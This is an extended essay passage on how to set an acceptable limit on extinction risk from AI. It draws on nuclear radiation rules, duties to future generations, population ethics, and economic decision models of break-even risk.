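Supporters of levelling up can reply that, for AI, setting a limit too loosely is worse than setting it too strictly. An overly strict limit delays the technology's benefits, but the government can relax it later, whereas nobody can correct a lax limit after an extinction. This is a good reason to choose a stricter limit than the best estimate suggests, but not to adopt whichever existing limit is strictest.

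A strict rule may also suit only the costs and benefits of its own industry. HSE can be strict about new houses near chemical plants because builders can usually put them somewhere else. A similarly strict limit on AI might rule out a system that would save many lives when no safer system could do the same work.

No society could afford to hold every risk to the strictest existing standard. At the turn of the century, about 1 in 13,000 British farming and forestry workers died at work each year. Reducing that to 1 in 1,000,000 would mean preventing almost 99% of those deaths, and workers in every other dangerous occupation would then have the same claim to protection. Viscusi calculated that even if the United States spent its entire economic output on preventing accidental deaths, it would have only $55 million to spend per death.

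A supporter could raise only AI to the strictest existing standard, but consistency would no longer be the reason. The case would depend on the severity of an AI catastrophe and on people's lack of consent to the risk. These are better reasons because they would still apply if regulators relaxed the other rules.

### Looser radiation rules in 2026

On 1 July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing ALARA from its regulations. McDermott (2026) reported in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* that the Energy Department had already stopped using the principle. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* that in late August the commission was still preparing to abandon ALARA.

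The legal dose limits would stay at 100 millirem a year for members of the public and 5,000 for workers. But operators would no longer have to try to reduce a public dose already below 25 millirem a year. Between 25 and 100, they could use a cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a reduction was worthwhile. The current objective for radioactive wastewater is 3 millirem a year or less.

The NRC estimates that 100 millirem a year raises a person's lifetime risk of dying from cancer from 20% to 20.35%. It assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, so the added risk at lower doses is easy to calculate:

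| Yearly dose to the public | Role in the rules | Added lifetime risk of fatal cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 millirem | Legal limit | about 1 in 290 |
| 25 millirem | Proposed level below which operators need do nothing more | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 millirem | Current objective for wastewater | about 1 in 9,500 |

The EPA's benchmark for benzene is a lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000. Only the wastewater objective comes close to that. The legal dose limit allows a risk about 35 times higher, even though the EPA's figure also includes cancers that patients survive. Much of the strictness of American radiation protection has therefore come from ALARA, and copying only the dose limit would leave that strictness out.

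The limit for workers, 5,000 millirem a year, is looser still. The epidemiologist David Richardson told Pappas that a worker who received that dose every year would have an added lifetime cancer risk of about 20%. OSHA considers one death per 1,000 workers a significant risk. Actual doses have averaged far below the limit while ALARA has been in force.

The NRC argues that ALARA led to inconsistent enforcement and to spending that did not meaningfully improve safety, National Law Review reports. The commission considered only clarifying the word "reasonable", but decided that this would leave the disputes unresolved, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). It expects doses to stay well below the limits, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists responds that ALARA already allows trade-offs with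 cost, and that the commission should improve it. The expected savings are small, at $9.53 million a year for the whole industry, while a single new plant can cost over $30 billion.

New evidence about radiation does not seem to be the main reason for the change. In May 2025 President Trump called the assumption that risk rises in proportion to dose "flawed" and ordered the NRC to reconsider its limits. The commission kept the assumption because it found no agreed alternative ready to use. Trump also wants to quadruple nuclear power production, as data centres and AI increase demand for electricity.

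If the law tied AI developers to whichever nuclear standard was in force, AI's demand for electricity could help loosen that standard and, with it, the limit on AI. A legislature could prevent this by writing a fixed number into the law, such as ONR's 1 in 100,000. It would then have to defend that number on its merits, since a stricter or looser rule elsewhere would no longer be a reason to change it.

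## Deriving a limit from duties to future generations

A limit on extinction risk could also rest on what people alive today owe to those who come after them. Such a limit would not change whenever a nuclear regulator changed its rules. Kent's figure of 10⁻²² a year took future lives into account, but only as the last step in scaling up a radiation limit. The American futurist Bruce Tonn tried to derive a limit from the duties themselves. Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, started from three:

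- The fairness criterion is a duty to treat later generations fairly.
- The unfinished business criterion is a duty not to let humanity end with its work undone.
- The maintaining options criterion is a duty to keep choices open for later generations.

An earlier article, *Futures sustainability* (Tonn, 2007), gives an idea of what the last two might involve. It describes finding Earth's life a home outside the solar system before the dying sun destroys the planet, a task that could take many thousands of years. It also repeats the old advice not to eat your seed corn. A generation could live comfortably and still burn the concentrated fuel that its successors would need to build spacecraft.

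Tonn derived an acceptable risk of extinction from each of three duties to future generations, and all three risks were 10⁻²⁰ or lower. A risk of 10⁻²⁰ is 1 in 100 billion billion, roughly the chance that a fair coin lands heads 66 times in a row.

### From a duty to a number

A duty of this kind does not specify a probability, so deriving one requires a further assumption. The following calculation, which is not Tonn's, shows the sort of assumption that leads to a figure this low. If humanity can expect to last another million years, with 10 billion people born each century, there would be 100 trillion future people. A 10⁻²⁰ chance of losing them all is an expected loss of one-millionth of a life, the same as a one-in-a-million risk of death for a single person.

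A limit of 10⁻²⁰ therefore follows if the expected deaths that the present generation may cause, across the whole future, can be no greater than the risk of death HSE finds broadly acceptable for one member of the public. Regulators are much less strict than this even with living people. A chemical plant that exposes each of its 5,000 neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in a million causes 0.005 expected deaths a year, and HSE does not usually press it to reduce the risk further.

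Other readings of the same duties give far looser limits. A generation might be treating its successors fairly if it leaves them as good a chance of survival as it received. Before modern technology, natural hazards were the main threat of extinction, and the philosopher Toby Ord puts their risk at about 1 in 10,000 a century. That is at least 100 trillion times higher than Tonn's figure, even if his covers only a single year.

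A duty to finish humanity's business does not obviously require keeping risks that small either. Someone who has promised to complete a dead friend's book does not break the promise by crossing the road to the library, even though the risk of being killed is far above 10⁻²⁰. The duty to keep options open can even count against a very strict limit, because a limit that stopped most research would rule out options that need highly advanced technology, such as leaving the solar system.

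### When a risk exceeds the limit

Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, considered what society should do if the estimated risk of extinction is above the acceptable level. They described six levels of action, ranging from doing nothing at Level I to an extreme war footing at Level VI, with whole economies organised around reducing the risk. The right level depends partly on which duty people accept. Tonn and Stiefel kept the perspectives of fairness and maintaining options, and their third was "no regrets".

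It also depends on the evidence. They expressed the risk over 1,000 years as a lower and an upper probability, because a single figure would hide how little anyone knows. For example, analysts might agree only that a hazard has between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity in that time. If the acceptable risk were 1 in 100, they could not tell whether the hazard exceeded it, and society would have to decide how much to do about the hazard without knowing.

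A limit of 10⁻²⁰ avoids this difficulty only because both ends of almost any estimate would be far above it. Such a limit would call for action against every known hazard, so it could not help society choose between a modest research programme and a war footing. That choice would depend on how large each risk was, how much a response could reduce it, and what people alive now would have to give up for it. In a 2007 article, Tonn insists that the world should help today's poor as well as protect the distant future, and an economy on a war footing would have less to spend on the poor.

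### Wronging people who will never exist

Many people regard human extinction as a tragedy, but Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that they agree less about why. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why one obvious answer, that extinction would wrong future people, is hard to establish. Kumar (2018) opens a discussion of risks to future generations with one of Parfit's cases, in which a society chooses a risky energy policy and, centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation from its buried waste. The radiation gives people a disease that kills them at about 40 and has no effects before then. But the policy also changed who met whom and when they had children, so the victims would never have existed under a safer one. If their lives were worth living, the policy did not make them worse off.

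This is the non-identity problem. Parfit concluded that the choice was still wrong, for reasons that do not depend on its making any particular person worse off.

Extinction raises a harder version of the problem. If a company takes a risk that could end humanity, people in the distant future will either live unharmed by the gamble or never exist, so none of them can complain. People born after the company's decision but before a catastrophe could complain, because they would die with everyone else.

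One reply is that a duty need not correspond to anyone's right. Meyer (2008), in *Intergenerational Justice*, argues that present generations have some such duties to future people, in addition to duties of justice. But a right at least suggests how much protection its holder can demand, so without one it is even harder to say what probability of harm the duty allows.

Ekeli takes a more modest approach. Nobody can predict what people in the distant future will want, but they will almost certainly have the same bodily needs as we do. Present people are therefore responsible for avoidable damage to the resources that meet those needs. This argument supports a strong duty to the people who will exist, but not a duty to ensure that future people exist.

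Contractualism, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, leads to a similar result. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In her 2017 article *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Elizabeth Finneron-Burns argued that people who never exist cannot reject anything, so the loss of their lives does not make extinction wrong. It can be wrong because of its effects on people who do exist, such as pain, early death, or despair at having no successors.

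*Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction* (Tonn and Tonn, 2025) counts falling birth rates as an extinction risk, because the world averages about 2.2 children per woman and humanity would eventually die out if the rate stayed below 2.1. On Finneron-Burns's account, an extinction caused by people freely choosing to have fewer children need not wrong anyone, whereas an AI system that killed 8 billion people would wrong all of them.

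Contractualism could therefore still support a limit on AI risk, but not one anywhere near 10⁻²⁰. Contractualists usually compare the complaints of individuals instead of adding them together. Each living person's complaint would be about their own chance of death, which leads back to limits on individual risk, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year for the public.

### Debts to the past

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2020), Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argued that extinction would wrong people in the past who gave up their lives or livelihoods for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They thought this would hold even if everyone alive agreed to let humanity end. Finneron-Burns replied that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice, and Kaczmarek and Beard answered her in a volume from the Institute for Futures Studies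 in Stockholm.

Her question is serious because a soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in freedom may already have achieved what he died for. Few people in the past made sacrifices so that humanity would last another million years. But some projects need future people, such as solving a scientific problem that takes centuries. Tonn's proposed duty to finish humanity's business may be easier to defend as a duty owed to those who began it.

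A duty to past generations avoids the non-identity problem because the people it is owed to definitely existed. It also does not grow with the number of people who might live in the future, so it gives a reason to avoid extinction but no reason to divide an acceptable risk by 100 trillion.

Tonn's 2007 article argues that humanity should be preserved because humans are the best hope for the rest of life on Earth, a reason that doesn't depend on harm to past or future people. If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve and carry life to other planets. Extinction would be the better outcome only if the chance of such a species evolving, multiplied by its chance of then succeeding, exceeded humanity's chance of success. If humanity had a 10% chance and a new species had a 20% chance of evolving, the new species would need more than a 50% chance of succeeding. Tonn thinks it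 is hard to justify having so much more faith in a successor. But he accepts that if people can't change their behaviour, it would be better for Earth's life if they died out sooner.

### Counting future lives

Parfit also compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everyone, and thought the second would be many times worse. The total view in population ethics gives the clearest reason. It holds that a world is better if it contains more happy lives, and the 1% who survived the first war could rebuild, with billions of people possibly following them. Other philosophers think adding a happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. On that view, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations is no further loss.

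If the present generation may risk no more than one-millionth of a life in total, as in the earlier calculation, the limit depends on whose lives count:

| Lives that count | Number at stake | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | about 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Future people, over a million years | 100 trillion | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Future people, over a billion years | 100 million billion | 10⁻²³ |

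Assumptions about population ethics and the length of the future together change the limit by a factor of about 10 million. Someone who ignored future people would still get a limit billions of times stricter than one in a million. Most of the strictness therefore comes from the rule against risking more than a tiny fraction of one life in total, and duties to future generations do not explain why anyone should accept that rule.

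A limit that relied on the total view would also bind many people who reject that view. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that research on existential risk has often assumed utilitarian and longtermist values that most people do not share. Existential risks are those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and longtermists give great weight to effects on the distant future.

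### Thorstad's argument about background risk

These calculations assume that humanity would otherwise last a very long time. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that this fits badly with the view that current extinction risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then:

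v(1 − r) ÷ r

The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand centuries if it is 0.1%.

Cutting this century's extinction risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever the starting risk, where v is the value of one century of human life. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. The first cut is ten times as likely to prevent extinction, but the future it saves is a tenth as long on average. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the background risk is higher. Removing 0.1 percentage points is worth a hundred times as much when the total risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

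Thorstad then tried assumptions that might make prevention more valuable. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%:

| What happens to risk after this century | Value, in centuries of human life |
|---|---|
| It stays at 20% a century | 0.1 |
| It stays at 20%, but each century is worth more than the last (linear growth) | 0.5 |
| It falls to 0.1% a century after 50 dangerous centuries | 0.1 |
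| It falls to 0.1% after ten dangerous centuries | 2.8 |
| It falls to 0.1% after two dangerous centuries | 16 |
| It falls to 0.01% after two dangerous centuries | 160 |

Prevention has enormous value only if the danger ends soon and risk then stays very low. Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting this. Humanity might become wiser and more united, but India and China each already have more than 15% of the world's people, so a world government would represent less than seven times as many people as either country's government does now. Colonies on other planets would protect against asteroids, but probably not against a superintelligent machine that had already taken control of Earth. He also doubts the argument that societies will spend enough on safety as they grow richer. He leaves aside the possibility that matters most for an AI limit, that AI itself will end the dangerous period.

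Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden (2025) challenge the special value of preventing extinction in another way. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, they argue that reducing extinction risk is not uniquely cost-effective in standard population models.

In Thorstad's model, a risk of 20% a century reduces the expected number of future people from 100 trillion to about 40 billion. With people alive today included, the earlier limit based on future lives rises from 10⁻²⁰ to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. That is 2,000 times looser, but still far too strict for anyone to use.

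Thorstad's argument, however, is about the value of reducing a risk, not whether anyone may impose one. If regulators used it to set the limit for AI, each developer could cite the danger from its rivals as a reason to take less care. That would be a bad reason, just as other people's reckless driving doesn't excuse speeding. His model also supports lasting rules over one-off precautions. If the risk starts at 20% per century, cutting it by 90% in this century alone is worth 0.9 centuries of human life, while cutting it by 90% in every century is worth 45. He doubts that institutions founded today could affect risk in the very distant future, but some might last a few centuries.

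### Natural risks above 10⁻²⁰

Even if the duties were beyond dispute, Tonn's figure of 10⁻²⁰ a year could not work as a limit on the total risk of extinction. Ord estimates the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 a century, or about one in a million a year, which is 100 trillion times Tonn's figure. Even if Ord's estimate were a billion times too high, the natural risk would still be 100,000 times the limit.

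*Preventing the Next Mass Extinction*, a related article on ethical standards for risk, argues that the world already meets its standard for human extinction, though "by chance, not by design". But the world can't already be meeting a total limit of 10⁻²⁰.

People also could not comply by removing the natural risks. They might learn to deflect asteroids, but Thorstad notes that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose research into deflection. The same technology could push an asteroid towards Earth, and they think mining or military use would make that more likely than the technology preventing an impact. If they are right, trying to meet the limit could increase the total risk.

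A defender of Tonn's figure can reply that it limits only the risks people impose. This is a natural way to read a duty to others, and safety regulators limit risk in a similar way. HSE's limits for a chemical plant cover the danger from the plant, not its neighbours' risk of heart disease. Kent's argument that natural dangers do not excuse artificial ones also supports this reading.

But ordinary activities would break the limit too. Suppose there is a one-in-a-trillion chance each year that air travel kills everyone by spreading a disease that would otherwise have died out. Divided among roughly 40 million flights a year, the risk is 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ per flight. Each flight would exceed the limit, and air travel as a whole would exceed it by a factor of 100 million. Nobody could prove that the true risk was below the limit, because the chance of a mistake in the calculation would be far greater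 than 10⁻²⁰.

A limit on imposed risk can also forbid actions that make everyone safer. A vaccine laboratory might add a 10⁻¹² yearly chance of extinction through an accident but remove a 10⁻⁹ chance from natural pandemics. It would exceed the limit by a factor of 100 million while reducing total risk. As with surgery, an existing danger can justify an action that would otherwise be wrong. The defender could allow the laboratory by counting only the net change in risk. An AI developer could use the same defence, but only with good evidence that its system would remove more extinction risk than it added.

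### The duties without the number

The duties remain plausible without the figure of 10⁻²⁰. Tonn and Tonn restate them without an acceptable level of risk, as duties to prevent extinction, sustain societies and keep options open for later generations. They suggest that doctors and futurists should talk about children and grandchildren instead of people in the distant future. They draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society must consider at least the next two generations. Many of those people are already alive, and others will be born whatever any AI company does, so a duty to protect them depends much less on disputed views about people who may never exist.

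If we also have a duty to the more distant future, extinction is worse than the deaths it would cause. Parfit's comparison of the two wars then gives a reason to set a stricter limit on the risk of extinction from AI than on the risk of a disaster that kills almost everyone. A limit based only on expected deaths would treat the two outcomes as nearly equal.

The duties also affect how much weight the benefits of AI should have. A patient with a terminal illness may lose a great deal if a medical advance arrives ten years late. Most people in the distant future would lose very little, because the advance would still arrive long before they were born, but they depend on humanity surviving. A developer therefore has a weak case for releasing a dangerous system quickly for the good of future generations, although a case based on patients alive now may be stronger.

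None of this shows how strict the limit should be. Someone who cares deeply about future generations could accept ONR's 1 in 100,000 a year as a ceiling on the risk of extinction, or insist on Russell's 1 in a billion. The duties are a reason to choose the lower figure, but choosing it also requires judging what the extra safety would cost and how much the present generation must give up for it.

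## Deriving a limit from decision analysis

A duty to protect humanity does not determine how much present people should give up for extra safety. Analysts can try to work this out with decision analysis, which compares a system's risks with its benefits and does not depend on what other industries tolerate. They list the possible outcomes of building the system and of not building it, give each outcome a probability and a value, and recommend building only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Decision analysis therefore compares whole futures, whereas a common price per life saved is used to compare one safeguard with the deaths it prevents.

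In the simplest case, the system either works or kills everyone. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone, G the gain if it works, and L the loss if it doesn't, both measured against never building it. Building is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × G > p × L

This rearranges to:

p < G ÷ (G + L)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. It is 50% if the gain equals the loss and 10% if the gain is a ninth of the loss.

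### A worked example

To use the formula, an analyst must measure extinction and extra income in the same units. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Jones (2023) did this with the value of a statistical life. A value of $10 million for a 40-year-old American with 40 years left comes to $250,000 per year of life, roughly six times the average annual consumption of about $40,000.

The analyst must also choose a value for risk aversion, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so a person has less reason to gamble what they already have on becoming very rich.

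Suppose that a successful AI system would permanently raise everyone's consumption tenfold, and that consumption would otherwise stay at today's level. Choose units in which 1% more consumption is worth 0.01. Losing a year of life then costs 6, and the calculation for each year is:

- Risk aversion of 1: the gain is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.3. The break-even risk is 2.3 ÷ (2.3 + 6) = 28%.
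- Risk aversion of 2: the gain is 1 − 1/10, or 0.9. The break-even risk is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 6) = 13%.

The two answers move further apart as the promised gains grow:

| Rise in consumption | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 1 | Break-even risk, risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10% | 8% |
| 10-fold | 28% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000-fold | 54% | 14% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 14% |

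At a risk aversion of 2, even infinite consumption adds only one unit a year to a life already worth six, so the break-even risk can never exceed 1 in 7. But at a risk aversion of 1, a large enough gain in consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing, which is one reason he gives more weight to risk aversion above 1.

### Growth against extinction

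Jones's full model allows for the fact that people would also get richer without AI. Consumption grows by 2% a year if society does without the technology and by 10% if it succeeds. Extinction, if it happens, comes at once. He also tried a case in which AI makes consumption infinite and one in which it halves death rates:

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
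|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a risk aversion of 2, including ordinary growth halves the break-even risk for infinite consumption, from 14% in the simple example to 7%, because people who turn down the gamble still become rich, only later. Jones (2025) wrote "We do not need a 4th flat screen TV" in a set of slides, arguing against gambling for consumption.

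In another version of the model, each year of using the technology brings 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction. At first, when a life is worth six times consumption, the 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. Life becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, and they should stop using the technology once a life is worth ten times consumption. With a risk aversion of 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a risk aversion of 2, people should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a total risk of 4%.

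If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is 12% from the start, and people should switch the system off immediately at either level of risk aversion. Experts' estimates of AI risk differ by far more than a factor of two, so the answer also depends heavily on how reliable those estimates are.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, considered a larger boom, in which AI takes over all economic decisions and either raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year or kills everyone immediately. They calculated that a planner acting for all of humanity, with a discount rate of 3% a year, would accept a 45% risk of extinction at a risk aversion of 1, 0.28% at 1.5, and about 0.001% at 2.

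They also calculated what the planner would pay to make the technology safe. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk could not be removed, the same planner would still build the system, because 10% is below the 45% limit. Both results hold because the promised growth is so fast. The remaining eighth of an economy growing at 30% a year would exceed the whole of an economy growing at 1.75% within eight years. At higher levels of risk aversion, the planner would either refuse to build the system or pay almost everything to make it safe.

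At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's break-even risk of 4.9% is more than 4,000 times Growiec and Prettner's, even though the faster growth in their model should have made theirs higher. The difference comes mainly from how much they assume life is worth. Jones values a year of life at six times annual consumption, whatever the risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner assume life has no value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results are consistent with people now consuming about 47,000 times that level. For an average American, subsistence would then be around a dollar a year.

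This assumption makes little difference at a risk aversion of 1, where it implies that a year of life is worth about 11 times yearly consumption. At a risk aversion of 2, it implies that a year of life is worth 47,000 times yearly consumption, or nearly $2 billion for an American. If people today instead consumed 50 times the subsistence level, the break-even risk would be about 1.1%, roughly 900 times higher. The strictest figures therefore depend on an assumption that is hard to reconcile with what people pay for safety.

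### Cures and longer lives

The prospect of medical progress raises the tolerated risk much more than the prospect of wealth does. In Jones's model, halving the death rate increases the break-even risk from 1.9% to 26.5%, even for people with a risk aversion of 3. Jones describes lower mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since both affect how long people live. More consumption, such as a fourth television, adds little to a comfortable life, but an extra year of that life is worth about as much as the years before it.

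Longer life accounts for nearly all of this effect. With a death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, the expected value of the future is 1 ÷ 0.02, or 50 years of life. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, the value rises to 1 ÷ 0.015, or 67 years. The gain is 17 years and the possible loss is 50, so the break-even risk is 25% even without any rise in income.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this reasoning furthest. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI far more capable than humans could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they might expect another 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%:

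(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

If the system added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even risk would be 33%. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery, and points out that 170,000 people already die every day.

The comparison with surgery raises a problem of consent, because a willing patient accepts the risk but the people affected by an AI launch may not. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and cannot wait as long as a healthy 20-year-old, who has much more to lose, so giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch. People also don't always want what such a calculation implies they should. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and hopes to reach 65, called the case for speed "abhorrent" under present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*).

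Life expectancy also doesn't show how deaths are distributed. Bostrom notes that the risk in his formula could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A 97% chance that everyone dies then counts the same as the certain death of 97% of people so that the rest can live for centuries. Hardly anyone would accept that trade. Jones's model likewise treats a 10% chance of extinction and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, though he accepts that many people see them differently.

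Bostrom does not propose 97% as a policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader objected that the calculation assumed away most moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not defend concern for existing people alone as the correct view, but thought it worth studying as one part of a more complicated view.

The strongest reason to doubt these high figures is that the benefits may not require the dangerous system. Medical progress raises the tolerated risk only if there is no safer way to get the same cures. If weaker AI tools could extend life expectancy to 200 years, the break-even risk in Bostrom's model would fall from 44% to about 12% at a 3% discount rate. Bostrom likewise concludes that a breakthrough against ageing from another source could justify a much longer delay.

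### Discounting the future

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as one today. Discounting therefore reduces the value of both the centuries AI might add to people's lives and the future that extinction would destroy. Its effect on the limit depends on which value it reduces more.

In Bostrom's model, discounting mostly shrinks the benefits. Without it, an immediate launch at a 50% risk of extinction is the best choice if safety research can't reduce that risk. With a 3% discount rate, the break-even risk is 44%, which is below the system's 50% risk, so nobody should ever launch it. If life afterwards would also be twice as good as life now, the break-even risk rises to 72%, and an immediate launch is again the better choice.

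In Growiec and Prettner's results, discounting also lowers the break-even risk at a risk aversion of 1, but it raises it at 1.5 and 2. With 30% growth, they find the following break-even risks:

| Discount rate | Risk aversion of 1 | Risk aversion of 1.5 | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 0.0007% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.0012% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 0.0013% |

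At a risk aversion of 1, extra wealth never stops adding to wellbeing, so patient people have more to gain from the boom. At 1.5 or 2, ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the highest wellbeing that consumption can provide. Patient people then gain little from getting there sooner and have more to lose.

Discounting also has a consequence that few people would accept. At a risk aversion of 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would build a system that was certain to kill everyone, as long as it did so at least 196 years later. Everything after the 196th year carries about 0.28% of the total weight, so losing all of it is about as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today.

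### Waiting, and people not yet born

The break-even risk comes from comparing building a system now with never building it, but a developer can usually wait and make the system safer. If a year's delay would cut the risk from 4% to 1% with little loss, launching at 4% is a mistake even if the break-even risk is 5%.

Bostrom's model gives a simple rule for when to stop waiting. Let b be the share of what matters that people lose in each year of delay, and r the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If a successful launch would end almost all of those losses, people should launch once the risk has fallen to about:

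b ÷ (b + r)

Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and so gives everyone a 1 in 40 chance of dying in each year of delay. That makes b 2.5%, although the actual death rate is below 1% a year. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, r is about 10.5%, and the threshold is 19%. Deployment should then wait about eight months for a system with a starting risk of 20%, and more than nine years for one with a starting risk of 50%. Bostrom expects research to advance fastest once a finished system is available to study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and pausing briefly before deployment, although he warns that a badly designed pause could become permanent or push development into secret military programmes.

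Counting future people usually lowers the threshold, because they lose little from a delay. The main cost of waiting for them is the chance that something else destroys humanity first. If the only aim is for humanity to survive, b becomes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes:

| What people lose by waiting | Yearly loss | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive, on Bostrom's assumption | 2.5% | 19% |
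| Humanity's future, if other dangers amount to 10% a century | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's future, if only natural dangers exist | 0.0001% | about 1 in 100,000 |

Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had weighed AI risk against other dangers in this way. He was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who care only about their own survival should accept larger risks, which is worrying if such people run AI companies.

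Jones describes an exception to this pattern. If AI makes people infinitely rich but doesn't lengthen their lives, giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. Birth rates stay the same in his model, so longer lives mean a larger population in every later generation. The result depends on the view that a world with more happy people is better. It would weaken if the Earth could support only a limited number of people, because longer lives would then leave room for fewer births.

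Safety spending is another way to reduce risk without giving up the benefits. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, started from the official value of about $10 million per American life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. He assumed that spending could remove up to half of a 1% extinction risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending was 15.8% of national output for ten years, without counting future generations. When he varied the assumptions, spending at least 1% was worthwhile in most cases. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to reduce a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

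### Arbitrary inputs

Decision analysis was meant to replace arbitrary limits with a calculation, but critics can reply that the calculation's inputs are arbitrary. Reasonable-looking models give break-even risks from about 0.001% to 97%, so people can choose inputs that produce the limit they want. A company that wants a lax limit can choose a risk aversion of 1 and promise to cure ageing, while an opponent can choose a risk aversion of 2 and a very high value of life.

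Evidence rules out some of these choices. Growiec and Prettner cite studies of individual behaviour that mostly put risk aversion above 1. The official value of a statistical life is hard to reconcile with $2 billion for one year of life. With Jones's value of life and a risk aversion of 2 or 3, the break-even risk falls in a much narrower range, between 1.9% and 7.1%, if AI brings only wealth.

But the evidence comes from people's choices about jobs, insurance and savings. Like the wages for risky work, these choices are a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner also warn that their model uses one number for both willingness to gamble and willingness to wait for consumption, which are different attitudes. How much future people should count is a moral question that no study of behaviour can settle, and some people would refuse to put a price on extinction at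 all.

Defenders of the method reply that its assumptions are at least visible. Anyone can change the discount rate in Jones's model and recalculate the result, which isn't possible with the judgement by which British ministers found the risk at Canvey Island just tolerable. Critics can also find mistakes. Tom Houlden extended Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* to ask when society should pause AI development. In August 2025 he announced an error in his code, and correcting it added recommended pauses that were missing from the original results.

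Stating the assumptions also shows what people must believe to accept a proposed limit. A company that defends a 25% risk of extinction must argue that its system would greatly lengthen lives, that no safer system could do so soon, and that a chance of everyone dying is no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths. Its opponents can then challenge each claim, which they could not do if the company simply called the risk acceptable.

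Analysts can also leave the final value judgement to someone else. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe near 1% and delay its progress by no more than a year. Based on forecasters' guesses, the total risk is 75% if the company goes at full speed. If safety research is just productive enough for the company to meet both conditions, devoting all its computing power to that research first could cut the risk to 8%, but customers would lose 13% of the value of its services over five years. The paper reports the risk and the lost services separately, so a legislature could weigh them itself.

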